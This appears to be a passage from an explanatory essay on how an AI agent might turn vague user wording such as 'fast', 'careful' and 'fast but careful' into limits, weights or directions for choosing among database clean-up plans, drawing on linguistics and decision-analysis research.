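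Qing and Franke add a term c for how readily people apply a given adjective, and let speakers choose each standard with a probability that grows with its total score. They estimated the model's settings from an earlier experiment by Stephanie Solt and Nicole Gotzner with 194 participants, then tested the model in a similar experiment with 96 people. Each participant saw 36 pictures at a time, for example cartoon characters of different heights, and ticked those they would call tall. The predictions accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the new answers. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because one of the four adjectives, "full", was missing from the earlier data and its value of c had to be estimated from the new answers. For "big", "dark" and "tall", which the model predicted without using the new answers, the figures were 97, 98 and 94 per cent, although it missed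 many individual points for "tall".

In Lassiter and Goodman's account, a listener has beliefs about how long jobs take but none about the standard for "fast". In Qing and Franke's, the speaker already knows roughly which standards people use, and the listener relies on that. Qing and Franke also object, in *Gradable Adjectives, Vagueness and Optimal Language Use*, that the earlier approach covers only interpretation and doesn't predict when speakers will use a word. For an agent with a database to clean, the difference between the accounts is fairly small. With the settings that Qing and Franke estimated for "tall", their model gives plan B a 77 per cent probability of counting as fast and plan C 12 per cent, compared with 75 and 23 per cent in Lassiter and Goodman's model.

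Both accounts also explain absolute adjectives, such as "straight", by the same mechanism. Most poles are straight or nearly so, and when many things are at the end of a scale, the most useful standard is at that end too. On this view, "accurate" would get its special standard from how often work is free of errors, not from a rule attached to the word.

Xiang and colleagues tested both models and found partial support for the older semantic theory. The models were better at predicting what degree people would infer from a sentence than whether people would call the sentence true. Their predictions improved when they were given the conventional standards that semanticists propose, such as an endpoint for "straight". An agent needs to infer what time a user has in mind when she says "fast", and also to judge whether she would call a result fast before reporting it that way.

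These models depend on the listener's beliefs about how common each degree is, and the same experiments showed that those beliefs are hard to measure. Xiang and colleagues showed 97 people sets of five pictures and asked which was the most likely, a question they admit was unnatural. The answers gave sensible-looking distributions, but asking people to rate every picture with a slider instead gave almost flat ones. An agent with access to the office's logs may know exactly how long past jobs took, but the relevant beliefs are the user's, and she may never have looked at the logs.

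### Fast for what

The discussion so far has assumed a known comparison class, but the request doesn't specify one. The user might mean fast for a database job, fast for anything she asks of a computer, or fast for that particular office. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, extended the threshold model to cover such cases. In their account, listeners pick the class that would have made the remark worth making. A basketball player described as tall is probably tall for a person, because being tall for a basketball player requires unusual height, whereas one described as short is probably short for a basketball player.

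For a database job, their pragmatic listener works out the time t and the class c together:

L₁(t, c | "fast", job) ∝ S₁("fast" | t, c) × P(t | job) × P(c | job)

P(t | job) represents what the listener knows about how long database jobs take, and P(c | job) is how likely people are to use each class when they talk about such a job. The speaker term, S₁, averages over the possible values of the standard for class c.

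Suppose most office software tasks finish in seconds, and database jobs are known to be slower. Of 100 database jobs, 30 would count as fast by the standards of database jobs, but only one by the standards of office software in general. If the user was equally likely to have either standard in mind before the agent considered the word "fast", the odds are 30 to 1 that she means fast for a database job. Even if she was ten times as likely to be thinking of software in general, the odds are still 3 to 1. So when a user who knows the job is slow asks for it "fast", the agent should normally take the more lenient reading. It should not conclude that she wants plan A, or something quicker still, because 20 minutes would be very slow for a spell-checker.

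By contrast, a user who complains that the job was slow may well be comparing it with software in general, and nearly every database job is slow by that standard. So the agent can't conclude that this run was slower than usual.

A literal listener gets these cases backwards because it chooses the class in which a fast member is most common. At any given cut-off in minutes, an office task is more likely than a database job to be quick enough, so the listener interprets "fast" as fast for office software. Likewise, it interprets "tall" as tall for a basketball player, since a random basketball player is more likely to be tall than a random person. According to Tessler and Goodman, this listener can't separate information about the thing being described from the question of which class the speaker has in mind. Whenever it considers a wider class, it treats the job as a typical member of that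 class and in effect ignores that it is a database job.

To see which listener people resemble, Tessler and Goodman recruited 837 participants online and kept 750 after checks on attention and understanding. They used 15 pairs of opposite adjectives, including "fast" and "slow", and 90 sets of categories. Each set had three specific categories within a broader one, with one expected to be high on the scale, one in the middle and one low. For height, one set was basketball players, golfers and jockeys, within the broader category of people. On each of 36 trials, a participant read a short scene and then completed a sentence about it. In one scene, John sees a basketball player and Mary says "They're tall", and the sentence to complete was "They're tall relative to other ___".

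The 26,317 usable answers followed the pragmatic pattern. For categories at the high end, such as basketball players for height, people named the specific category more often after the negative adjective ("short") than after the positive one ("tall"). The effect reversed by about the same amount for categories at the low end, and the adjective made no reliable difference for those in the middle. One item closely resembles the slow database job. People expect elephants to be slow for animals, and they were more likely to understand "fast" as fast for an elephant than "slow" as slow for an elephant.

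Expectations of this kind explain the direction of the effect but only a modest part of the differences between items. A version of the model that gave every class the same starting probability accounted for about 14 per cent of those differences. Adding a preference for everyday categories, such as "dogs" over "animals", raised this to 71 per cent, and adding how often people use each category's name raised it to 77 per cent. An agent would therefore need to know both how long the work takes and how its users normally talk about it. "Database job" may be an everyday category for an engineer but not for someone in sales.

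Two of the model's simplifications also matter for the request. It allows only two classes, but 15 per cent of the participants' answers named something else. Some people compared expensive chicken at a butcher's with other butchers, not with other meat, and a user could likewise compare the agent with the contractor who did the job last year. The model also assumes that speaker and listener share the relevant knowledge. A user who doesn't know that database jobs are slow may mean fast for office software, and an agent that judged speed against other database jobs would then be too lenient.

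The same reasoning suggests how an agent could interpret an empty result from the range rule. People seldom ask for what they believe is impossible. If no plan is both fast and careful by the agent's standards, a better first guess is that the user had another comparison class in mind, perhaps the week of manual work, or doesn't know what the options are. Tessler and Goodman didn't study requests, so this goes beyond their evidence.

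The name people use for a thing can also affect what they compare it with. Tessler and Goodman note that the four-year-olds in Barner and Snedeker's experiments judged a "tall pimwit" only against other pimwits, not against the objects with a different name. If the user would call plan F an audit and not a clean-up, its 370 minutes shouldn't affect whether plan D counts as fast.

### The same plans, different people

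People looking at the same set of objects don't all use the same cut-off. Pezzelle and Fernández (2023), in *Semantic Adaptation to the Interpretation of Gradable Adjectives via Active Linguistic Interaction*, showed 20 people pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular shape was big or small. The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary speaker who follows the range rule with k at 0.29. People agreed with this speaker more often than chance in the ten pictures where the shape's size was well away from the speaker's cut-off, but not in the ten where it was close. They also agreed less with one another on the close cases.

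Pezzelle and Fernández illustrate such differences with three imaginary speakers whose values of k are 0.29, 0.4 and 0.5. Here is what those speakers would make of the original five plans, if each used the same k for both words:

| k | Fast | Careful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | up to 33.2 minutes: A, B, C | up to 30.4 errors: D, E | none |
| 0.4 | up to 42 minutes: A, B, C | up to 41.2 errors: B, C, D, E | B, C |
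| 0.5 | up to 50 minutes: A, B, C, D | up to 51 errors: B, C, D, E | B, C, D |

Plan C counts as both fast and careful once k reaches about 0.33, close to the 0.29 that fitted people best on average. The average is a poor guide here because an agent that adopts it will tell some users that their request is impossible when, by their own standards, two or three plans would satisfy it. Plans A and E don't count as both for any of the three speakers, so an agent looking for a plan that is both can rule them out even if it is unsure of k.

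Some of the variation may have causes that an agent could discover. Pezzelle and Fernández cite work by Steven Verheyen and colleagues suggesting that people judge who is tall or heavy partly by comparison with their own bodies. Similarly, a user who has cleaned the database by hand might compare the agent with herself, though nobody seems to have tested this for speed at work. Pezzelle and Fernández also cite Solt's proposal that people weight the dimensions of an adjective differently, which would affect "careful" far more than "fast". In a further experiment, participants who could ask the imaginary speaker questions matched its use of "big" and "small" more closely than those who only learned whether their answers were right.

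## Whether the words set a limit, a weight or a direction

An agent that knows what counts as fast must still decide how to use that standard. It might discard every plan that isn't fast, weigh speed against other considerations, or just look for something quicker than last time. Each approach uses a different formula, and the formulas can lead to different plans even when the standards stay the same.

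### Four formulas

A limit, or constraint, removes plans before the agent compares the rest. With s as the longest time that still counts as fast, the agent would

minimise errors(x), subject to minutes(x) ≤ s

A weighted sum removes nothing. It needs both objectives on comparable scales, so let t be the time rescaled so that 10 minutes is 0 and 90 minutes is 1, and e the errors rescaled so that 2 is 0 and 100 is 1. Lower is better for both. With a reward weight w on time, the agent would

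minimise w × t(x) + (1 − w) × e(x)

| Plan | t | e | Time weights at which the plan wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | above 0.83 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.388 | 0.47 to 0.83 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.327 | none |
| D | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| E | 1 | 0 | below 0.11 |

(These bands would move if the ranges used for rescaling did.)

Under strict priority, which mathematicians call lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, the second objective only breaks ties in the first. If errors come first, plan x beats plan y when

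errors(x) < errors(y), or errors(x) = errors(y) and minutes(x) < minutes(y)

The last form starts from the plan the user has now, x₀, and looks for a change in one direction:

minutes(x) < minutes(x₀), with errors(x) as close as possible to errors(x₀)

### Matching the wording to a formula

The grammar of a request suggests which formula to try first. "Fast" implies a standard of speed, so it looks like a limit. "Equally" compares how important the objectives are, so it suggests weights. "First" puts one objective ahead of the other, and "faster" compares a plan with something the user already knows. In "as fast as possible without errors", the first half gives the quantity to minimise and the second half sets a limit.

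| Request | Proposed formula | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| "fast" | limit on time, then fewest errors | C |
| "fast and careful equally" | weighted sum with w = 0.5 | B |
| "careful first" | strict priority for errors | E |
| "faster", said about plan D | less time than D, errors as close as possible to D's | C |
| "as fast as possible without errors" | least time, subject to zero errors | none |

The table uses the range rule's limit of 33.2 minutes for "fast". The matching is only a proposal, and counterexamples are easy to find.

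Someone who tells a taxi driver "I need to get to the hospital fast" means something closer to "as fast as you reasonably can", because every minute counts. She won't be happy if he drives just fast enough to meet a time limit and then stops for petrol. A limit works better when finishing well within it is no more useful than just meeting it. If the user's meeting starts in half an hour, plan C's timing is as good as plan A's, and plan C leaves 66 fewer errors.

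"Careful first" causes more trouble. Under strict priority, plan F, the audit that takes 370 minutes and leaves one error, beats plan E, which leaves two. Almost nobody who says "careful first" wants to wait another 280 minutes for a single record. A limit fits her better, with the agent picking the fastest plan that is careful enough. With the range rule's limit of 30.4 errors, that is plan D. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert leave open whether some objectives should always take priority, at least until they reach a threshold. In their toy problem, an agent with a flexible but conservative trade-off found a solution more quickly than one that had to reach a safety threshold before pursuing performance.

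The result for "equally" depends on what the agent makes equal. With equal weights on raw minutes and errors, D wins. After rescaling, B wins, 0.256 to 0.281. The user may also mean that neither objective should get much worse to improve the other, which a weighted sum cannot express. At w = 0.5, it gives A and E the same score as a plan halfway along both scales, although A is as bad as possible on errors and E is as bad as possible on time.

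"Faster" gives the direction of a change but not its size. All five plans are on the Pareto frontier, so any faster plan leaves more errors, though users who say "faster" often assume that everything else will stay the same. If the user wants something faster than D, moving to C leaves 26 more errors. If she wants something faster than B, the only option is A, which saves ten minutes but leaves 60 more errors. Whether the extra speed is worth the errors might therefore depend on which plan she starts from.

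No plan meets "as fast as possible without errors". The agent could read "without errors" loosely and run E, which leaves two errors, or read it as a strong way of saying "careful" and run D. But the user may have a reason for requiring zero errors, and an agent that accepts two without telling the user has changed the task.

### Which word sets the limit

Two requests that sound nearly the same can give very different results, depending on which word sets the limit. Under the range rule's standards, A, B and C are fast enough, so "as careful as possible while still fast" selects C, which has the fewest errors of the three, at 34. Only D and E are careful enough, so "as fast as possible while still careful" selects D, the quicker of the two, with eight errors. The user who asked for as much care as possible therefore gets more errors than the one who asked for as much speed as possible.

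This happens because the standards are strict. For a more lenient speaker, who sets each limit halfway along the range, a plan is fast at up to 50 minutes and careful at up to 51 errors. The first request then gives D and the second gives B. An agent therefore can't assume that the word next to "as possible" will have the greater influence, because a tight limit set by the other word leaves few plans to choose from.

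When the words set a limit, the agent can also misjudge it by a wide margin and still choose correctly. "As careful as possible while still fast" gives C for any time limit from 30 minutes up to just under 50. But at 29 minutes the choice drops to B.

Changing a weight can also alter the plan suddenly or not at all. Raising the weight on time from 0.46 to 0.48 replaces D with B and multiplies the errors by five, but raising it further to 0.82 changes nothing. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain a similar pattern on smooth frontiers, where the weight corresponds to the frontier's slope, so evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced solutions. An agent that moves a weight slightly because the user said "slightly faster" therefore has little control over how much the plan will change.

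### Why no weight ever selects plan C

Each of the five plans is a point on a graph with minutes along the bottom and errors up the side. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine how steep it is. The best plan is the last one the line touches as it slides towards the bottom left corner.

A straight line from B to D passes through 29.3 errors at 30 minutes. Plan C has 34, so it sits above the line, in a dent in the frontier. Whatever weights are given to time and errors, B or D scores better than C. If C left 29 errors, it would be selected, but only for users who would give up between about 55 and 57 seconds to avoid an error.

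The general result, according to Das and Dennis, is that weighted sums reach every part of the frontier only when the frontier is convex, meaning that it has no such dents. Trying more weights doesn't help. A limit can reach C, and so can a different kind of score, the weighted Chebyshev score. It counts only the objective on which a plan does worst:

minimise the larger of w × t(x) and (1 − w) × e(x)

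With weights of 0.57 on time and 0.43 on errors, the scores are:

| Plan | 0.57 × t | 0.43 × e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| B | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.143 |
| D | 0.285 | 0.026 | 0.285 |
| E | 0.570 | 0 | 0.570 |

C wins. The weights are inversely proportional to C's values of t and e, which makes its two terms almost equal. To beat a plan whose terms are exactly equal, another plan would have to be better on both objectives, and no plan on the frontier can be beaten that way. The same method therefore works for any plan on the frontier that isn't already the best on one objective. C wins for any weight on time between about 0.40 and 0.61, so the weights don't need to be exact.

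That range includes equal weights, so the Chebyshev score is another way to read "fast and careful equally", in which the agent prioritizes whichever objective is doing worse. Three answers are now consistent with what the user said: D with raw units, B with rescaled ones and C with the Chebyshev score.

Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that researchers often recommend methods that split a non-convex problem into many single-score problems. The choice of score matters, though. With the weights above, a plan that took 30 minutes and left only 20 errors would have the same Chebyshev score as C, because time is the worse objective for both. Adding a small weighted sum to the score breaks such ties.

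Some scores fall between the two extremes. Smith and colleagues propose penalties that grow exponentially as an objective gets worse. If the agent minimises a similar formula, exp(5t) + exp(5e), it chooses C, which scores 8.6, over B, which scores 8.8. Vamplew and colleagues think that such non-linear functions represent what people want more accurately but require more complicated algorithms. The agent has to apply them to the totals for the whole job, not to each step. A 30-minute limit covers the time for the whole database, so an agent can't check it one record at a time.

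If the agent can divide the work, it can get around the dent by running plan B on two thirds of the records and plan D on the rest. If time and errors scale with the number of records, the job takes 30 minutes and leaves about 29 errors, which is better than C. The weighted sum still wouldn't single out this mixture, because it ties for first place at only one exchange rate, where B, D and every other mixture of them tie too. The agent would still need the 30-minute limit. Some work is also harder to divide. Finding duplicates, for example, means comparing records across the whole database.

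### A system built on limits

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, apply limits to language-model agents. Their method rewrites an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every task, and leaves the model itself alone. The aim is the highest rate of completed tasks, subject to a numerical limit on each of several costs, such as excess tool calls. To rank prompts, CAPO uses

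score = task success − Σ λᵢ × (costᵢ − limitᵢ)

Each limit has a multiplier λᵢ. After every round of rewriting, the method raises the multiplier if the best prompts exceed that limit and lowers it if they stay below it. Another language model then writes new versions, with instructions to focus on the limits with large multipliers. The scores in each round are weighted sums, but the weights keep changing until the prompts meet the limits.

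Dong and colleagues argue that fixed weights can't reliably enforce limits, because changing them to repair one violation often causes another. Ranking by Pareto dominance can fail too, since every option on the frontier may lie outside the limits. They tested the methods on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with two models each. The limits covered requests for human help, excess tool calls and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six settings. Two methods with fixed, equal weights each did so in one setting, and the method based on Pareto ranking did so in none.

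The results also show that strict limits can rule out the prompt that completes more tasks. In the retail tasks with GPT-5.1, the Pareto method's prompt completed 75 per cent of tasks and CAPO's 62.5 per cent. The Pareto method's prompt failed because its excess tool use was 53.8 per cent, above the limit of 50, and it was 5,520 characters long, above the limit of 5,000. Rejecting it was right if those limits came from a contract, but many users would prefer it if the limits were only somebody's rough idea of "not too many" and "fairly short". CAPO starts from numbers chosen in advance, so it doesn't help turn "careful" into a number such as 30.4 errors, and it enforces a badly guessed limit as strictly as a well-founded one.

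The same kind of multiplier can also miss the best plan within a limit. Suppose an agent used one to minimise errors under a limit of 33.2 minutes, with λ as the number of errors that one minute is worth. At λ = 1, plan D ranks first but is over the limit, so the agent raises λ. Once λ passes 1.07, plan B ranks first with 13 minutes to spare, so the agent lowers λ again. It alternates between D and B and never ranks C first, although C has the fewest errors of the plans within the limit. The theoretical analysis of CAPO assumes strong duality, which excludes cases like this. With only five plans, the agent can avoid the problem by discarding those over the limit and choosing the most accurate one left.

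### A system that treats a remark as a push

Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, treat a user's words as a direction. CUPID helps someone choose a language model for long-term use. It shows her answers from two models, asks which she prefers, and updates an estimate of how much she would like each model in the pool. She can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". Another language model then marks every candidate 1 if it fits the remark and 0 if it doesn't, and those marked 1 receive a bonus:

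bonus = the larger of (k × SD) and a minimum, where k can't exceed a cap

SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' current scores, so the bonus is large when the scores are far apart and small when they are close. A remark therefore has a noticeable effect without overwhelming what the system has learned from the comparisons.

The same rule works on the database plans. Suppose the agent has been using a weight of 0.4 on time. Lower scores are better, and D leads with 0.237, followed by B at 0.283 and C at 0.296. The user says "faster", so A, B and C qualify for the bonus. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.13. A bonus of half the standard deviation brings B down to 0.218, ahead of D, but a bonus of a quarter leaves D in the lead. A can't win with any size of bonus, because B gets the same bonus and starts with a better score. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example,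 in which a remark lifts the model o4-mini above GPT-5 while GPT-5 nano, which had done much worse in earlier rounds, stays behind.

This is a sensible way to treat "faster", since it moves the choice in the right direction and is unlikely to jump to the extreme. But the yes-or-no mark throws away the difference between a plan that is slightly faster and one that is five times as fast. It also gives "I need a cheap model" and "I want a cheaper model" the same kind of bonus, although the first seems to set a standard and the second only a direction. A user who can't afford more than a certain price might still end up with an expensive model that did very well in the comparisons. (CUPID has a separate budget for the cost of the search.)

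The bonus does imply an exchange rate. Nguyen and colleagues show that a unit of bonus offsets a fixed amount of extra cost, with the amount depending on the system's settings. In the database example, half a standard deviation is worth about 11 errors, a figure the user who said "faster" never agreed to.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 20 users with a language model and had them search a pool of 25 models. CUPID found a best match every time, with or without remarks. Remarks reduced the average number of rounds in three of the four groups of users, for example from 4.2 to 2.2, and made no difference in the fourth. With remarks, the search cost slightly less in two groups but more in the other two, rising in one from 2.2 to 7 cents. The remarks were probably clearer than what people would write, because the language model that wrote them had the simulated user's list of objectives. A study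 with 51 human participants compared CUPID with a different selection method, so it doesn't show how much the remarks contributed.

### What "but" adds

The word "but" in "fast but careful" may indicate which quality matters more. *Cooperative versus argumentative communication*, by van Rooy (also spelled van Rooij), describes an account by Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot, linguists who studied how words serve to argue for conclusions. "This restaurant is expensive, but good" is a reason to go there, while "This restaurant is good, but expensive" is a reason to stay away. Both sentences contain the same facts, so the order must make the difference.

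Rocci, Greco and colleagues (2020), in *The significance of the adversative connectives aber, mais, ma (‘but’)*, state the account more exactly. In "P but Q", P is an argument for some conclusion R, and Q is a stronger argument against R. Jayez and Winterstein (2013), in *Additivity and probability*, propose that "and", by contrast, joins arguments for the same conclusion, each of which adds some support of its own.

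*What but-sentences argue for* (Winterstein, 2012) argues that "but" always needs a conclusion, R, that one half of the sentence supports and the other opposes, and that listeners who can't find R in the context must infer it from the sentence. An agent told to be "fast but careful" has to supply R itself. R could be "run only a few checks", which "fast" supports and "careful" opposes. If the second half carries more weight, "fast but careful" favours care, "careful but fast" favours speed, and "fast and careful" leaves the matter open. If R is instead "the work will be sloppy", then "but careful" denies that speed excuses sloppiness. Care is then a limit, and the agent should run the fastest careful plan.

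Either way, the account ranks speed and care but doesn't give them numerical weights. Suppose "fast but careful" means that care gets more than half the weight on the rescaled scales. D wins over most of that range, but B wins when the weight on time is just below 0.5, and E wins when it is below 0.11. For "careful but fast", B or A wins. The difference in wording therefore gives some support for preferring D in the first case and B in the second, but only if a stronger argument corresponds to a larger weight, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

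Rocci and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, in which P and Q together merely fail to support R. On this reading, a user who adds "but careful" only stops the agent from concluding that speed is all she wants. This makes A a poor choice but gives the agent little information about the other four plans.

Some programs that classify the sentiment of a text, meaning whether it is positive or negative, have put a number on "but". *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) uses the rule that a sentence generally has the sentiment of the clause after "but". *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (2016) applies a weighting of −0.25 to the clause before "but", assuming that readers find it less relevant. If this means a cut of a quarter, "fast but careful" would give time a weight of 0.43, and the weighted sum would select D. "Careful but fast" would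 give time a weight of 0.57 and select B. The Chebyshev score selects C for both versions, so whether word order changes the selection can depend on the formula.

The figure also comes from a different task, in which the program has to recover the overall verdict of a reviewer who writes "expensive, but I love it". A user who asks for a fast but careful job may not have weighed speed against care at all. Even for reviews, the rule is less reliable than it looks. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018), nine people rated each sentence that contained "but" in a standard test set, and their ratings showed considerable ambiguity. *‘But’ Implicatures* suggests a possibility that earlier research had overlooked, which is that the last argument in a sequence might get more weight whatever word comes before it. In that case "fast, careful" would also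 favour care, and the agent would be wrong to attribute that preference to "but".

Sometimes "but" contrasts two things without ranking them. Toosarvandani discusses sentences that contrast "tall" with "short" without the further implications that "but" often carries. A user might ask the agent to be "fast with the street names but careful with the duplicates". She has told it where to spend its time, so it should run quick checks on the street names and slow ones on the possible duplicates.

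## From stated importance to numerical weights

A user who wants an agent to weigh speed against care may say that "care matters more than speed". The agent can't set weights from this alone, because whether care matters more depends on how much care and how much speed she is comparing, and she has specified neither amount. For example, she would probably wait ten minutes to avoid 60 misspelt street names, but she would hardly wait an hour to avoid one.

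The decision analyst Ralph Keeney has long warned against such statements. In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, he argues that it is meaningful to say that one casualty fewer is as desirable as saving five million dollars, but not that reducing casualties is five times as important as reducing costs. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls the first kind of statement a value trade-off, which states how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. For the database, that is the exchange rate in minutes per error. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) discusses people who give an objective much the same weight however wide its range is, and quotes Keeney, who calls this "the most common critical mistake".

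### Equal weights before and after plan F

When an agent rescales each objective from 0 to 1, the weight on time no longer applies to a minute. It applies to the whole distance between the quickest plan and the slowest. To get back to minutes per error, the agent has to undo the rescaling:

minutes per error = (weight on errors ÷ weight on time) × (range of times ÷ range of errors)

With equal weights the first ratio is 1, so the ranges alone set the exchange rate. Plan F, the audit that takes 370 minutes and leaves one error, stretches the range of times and hardly touches the range of errors:

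| | Plans A to E | Plans A to F |
|---|---|---|
| Range of times | 80 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Range of errors | 98 | 99 |
| What one error fewer is worth at equal weights | 49 seconds | 3 minutes 38 seconds |
| Score of plan B (lower is better) | 0.256 | 0.211 |
| Score of plan D | 0.281 | 0.091 |
| Plan chosen | B | D |

Plans B and D have not changed, and the user still says that speed and care are equally important, but F causes the agent to switch from B to D, even though F itself scores as badly as A. D is worth choosing once avoiding an error is worth more than 56 seconds. The value of 49 seconds was just below that threshold, and the value of 3 minutes 38 seconds is well above it.

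The choice can also change without an outlandish plan. Suppose the agent drops plan A from the original five, perhaps because 100 errors breaks an office rule. The remaining times range from 20 to 90 minutes and the errors from 2 to 40. With equal weights, one error now counts as much as about 1 minute 50 seconds, and the choice moves from B to D.

To keep the rate at 49 seconds after F joins, the agent would have to put 0.82 on time and 0.18 on errors. The user, who just called speed and care equally important, would have to say that speed is more than four times as important. Her preferences haven't changed, but the weight on time now has to cover 360 minutes instead of 80.

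### Whether people adjust their weights

Experiments suggest that people don't change their stated weights enough when the ranges change, so an agent probably can't avoid the problem by showing the user the new list and asking her again.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments using three ways of asking people for weights. As Baron describes the task, people weighed a job's salary against its holidays. The salary ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and the holidays ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so the weight of holidays relative to salary should double. When people just rated importance, that weight didn't rise.

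von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared two procedures. In one, people stated the ratios between weights directly. In the other, the researchers worked out the weights by regression. The adjustment was too small with both, though less so with regression.

They also devised an index for the size of the adjustment. It uses the odds of a weight, which are the weight divided by one minus the weight:

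range sensitivity = (actual change in the odds) ÷ (change in the odds that the new range requires)

A person who ignores the range scores 0, and one who adjusts fully scores 1. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected published values, among them these:

| Experiment | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|
| von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.17 to 0.75, mean 0.34 |
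| Fischer, direct ratings of importance | 0.12 |
| Fischer, swing weights | 0.62 |
| Fischer, trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

These sensitivities are too low for the database example. A user might be willing to give up 49 seconds to avoid an error, and might have called speed and care equal when she saw plans A to E. When F joins, the odds of her weight on time should rise from 1 to 4.45. With a sensitivity of 0.34 they reach only 2.17, so the agent acts as if she would give up 100 seconds to avoid an error, and it runs D instead of B. She would need a sensitivity above 0.83 to get B, which is higher than any value in the table. The example is harsh because her true rate is close to the point where B and D tie. But users don't know where the ties are, and an agent that has only their weights can't tell how close they are to a tie.

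The same behaviour can be read more charitably. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people already have plausible ranges in mind when they judge importance, and won't change their weights because of a fairly spurious change in the options. On this view, a user who ignores F is being sensible. She had ordinary clean-up jobs in mind, and the agent made the mistake by widening the scale her weights applied to. However, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over specified ones. Monat objects that nobody had asked their participants for the best and worst values they could imagine, so the "intuitive" ranges were still tied to the options on offer.

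### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks the user to compare changes across each objective's full range. The agent describes an imaginary plan that combines the worst level of each objective, which for A to E means 90 minutes and 100 errors. The user chooses which objective she would first move from its worst level to its best, and that swing gets 100 points. She then rates the other swing against it.

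With two objectives the improved plans are familiar ones. Cutting the time to 10 minutes gives plan A, and cutting the errors to two gives plan E. To say "care first, speed second" is therefore to prefer E to A. Suppose she does, and says that the swing in time is worth 60 points. The calculation is short:

- weight on errors: 100 ÷ 160 = 0.625
- weight on time: 60 ÷ 160 = 0.375
- value of one error fewer: (0.625 ÷ 0.375) × (80 ÷ 98) = 1.36 minutes, or 1 minute 22 seconds

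The agent runs D. In the last step, it assumes that all errors are equally bad and all minutes are equally valuable. The user may want to dispute this if one of the wrong records belongs to her biggest customer.

With F added, the worst imaginable plan takes 370 minutes. F has the fewest errors, so "care first" would now mean preferring F to A, that is, waiting six more hours to cut errors from 100 to one. At 1 minute 22 seconds per error, avoiding 99 errors is worth about 135 minutes, far less than the extra 360 minutes. A consistent user would now put speed first, giving it 100 points and care 37. So even the order of importance, which looks like the safest part of what she said, can reverse without any change in her preferences.

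In practice she probably wouldn't adjust that far. With Fischer's figure of 0.62 for swing weights, her new answer would value an error at 1 minute 56 seconds. That is about 40 per cent too high, but she would still choose D, which is the best option at any value from 56 seconds to 6 minutes 40 seconds.

Why not just ask for the exchange rate? Fischer's trade-off method comes close to this. People changed one end of the more important range, for example by lowering the top salary, until the two ranges mattered equally. Their answers were a little more sensitive to range than swing weights, but they also gave the most important objective more weight than the other two methods did. Baron found a different distortion when he asked 53 people about travelling further to buy something cheaper. From their answers he worked out what an hour was worth to them:

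| Question | CD player | Television |
|---|---|---|
| How much would you pay to save an hour's travel? | $16 per hour | $29 per hour |
| How long would you travel to get the lowest price? | $40 per hour | $76 per hour |

The televisions cost three times as much as the CD players, and people seem to have judged the saving partly as a proportion of the price, even though the hour in the car was the same in both cases. A user might similarly put a lower value on avoiding an error in a database of a million records than in one of 10,000, even if each wrong record does the same damage. Leaving out the ranges can help. In experiments that Baron and Greene published in 1996, people named an amount on each dimension so that the two were equal in value, and this reduced the insensitivity further. An agent could do the same by asking the user to fill in both numbers in the sentence "I would wait __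 minutes to avoid __ errors".

Monat prefers to keep people's importance weights and change the scale. The user names a time she would call excellent and one she would call terrible, whether or not any plan reaches them, and does the same for errors. If she names 10 minutes and two hours for time, and 0 and 100 for errors, equal weights make one extra error as bad as 66 extra seconds. The agent then runs D, whether or not F is on the list.

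Monat had 42 graduate students and staff choose among three cars priced between $22,900 and $23,100. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier but had slightly better mileage and styling. When people set their own scales, everyone's weights ranked the Saturn higher. With swing weights, six of the 42 had the Cavalier ranked higher, which Monat attributes to the large weights that some people gave to a price range of only $200. Two thirds of the participants preferred rating importance to swing weighting.

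Monat designed the cases to expose this weakness, with nearly equal prices on an objective that many buyers weight heavily, and he judged the answers by his own expectation of the right one. A fixed scale also shifts the difficulty to choosing the endpoints. His participants placed a very poor price for a family car anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000. If the database user had called one hour terrible instead of two, the same equal weights would have made one error count as much as 30 seconds, and the agent would have chosen B. Still, she can state an endpoint and the agent can repeat it back to her, and it doesn't change when the agent thinks of another plan. That seems to be an advantage for an agent that generates its own options.

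### Turning words and rankings into ratios

Many users won't want to assign points to anything. They may be willing to say that care is "moderately" or "strongly" more important, and the best-known method for converting such words is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. People compare the objectives in pairs, and each verbal answer becomes a ratio from 1 to 9. The table in *Criteria prioritization for the sustainable development of second-generation bioethanol in Thailand* has the usual wording: 1 for equal importance, 3 for moderate, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for extreme, with the even numbers in between. With only two objectives and a ratio r, the weights are

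weight on errors = r ÷ (r + 1), weight on time = 1 ÷ (r + 1)

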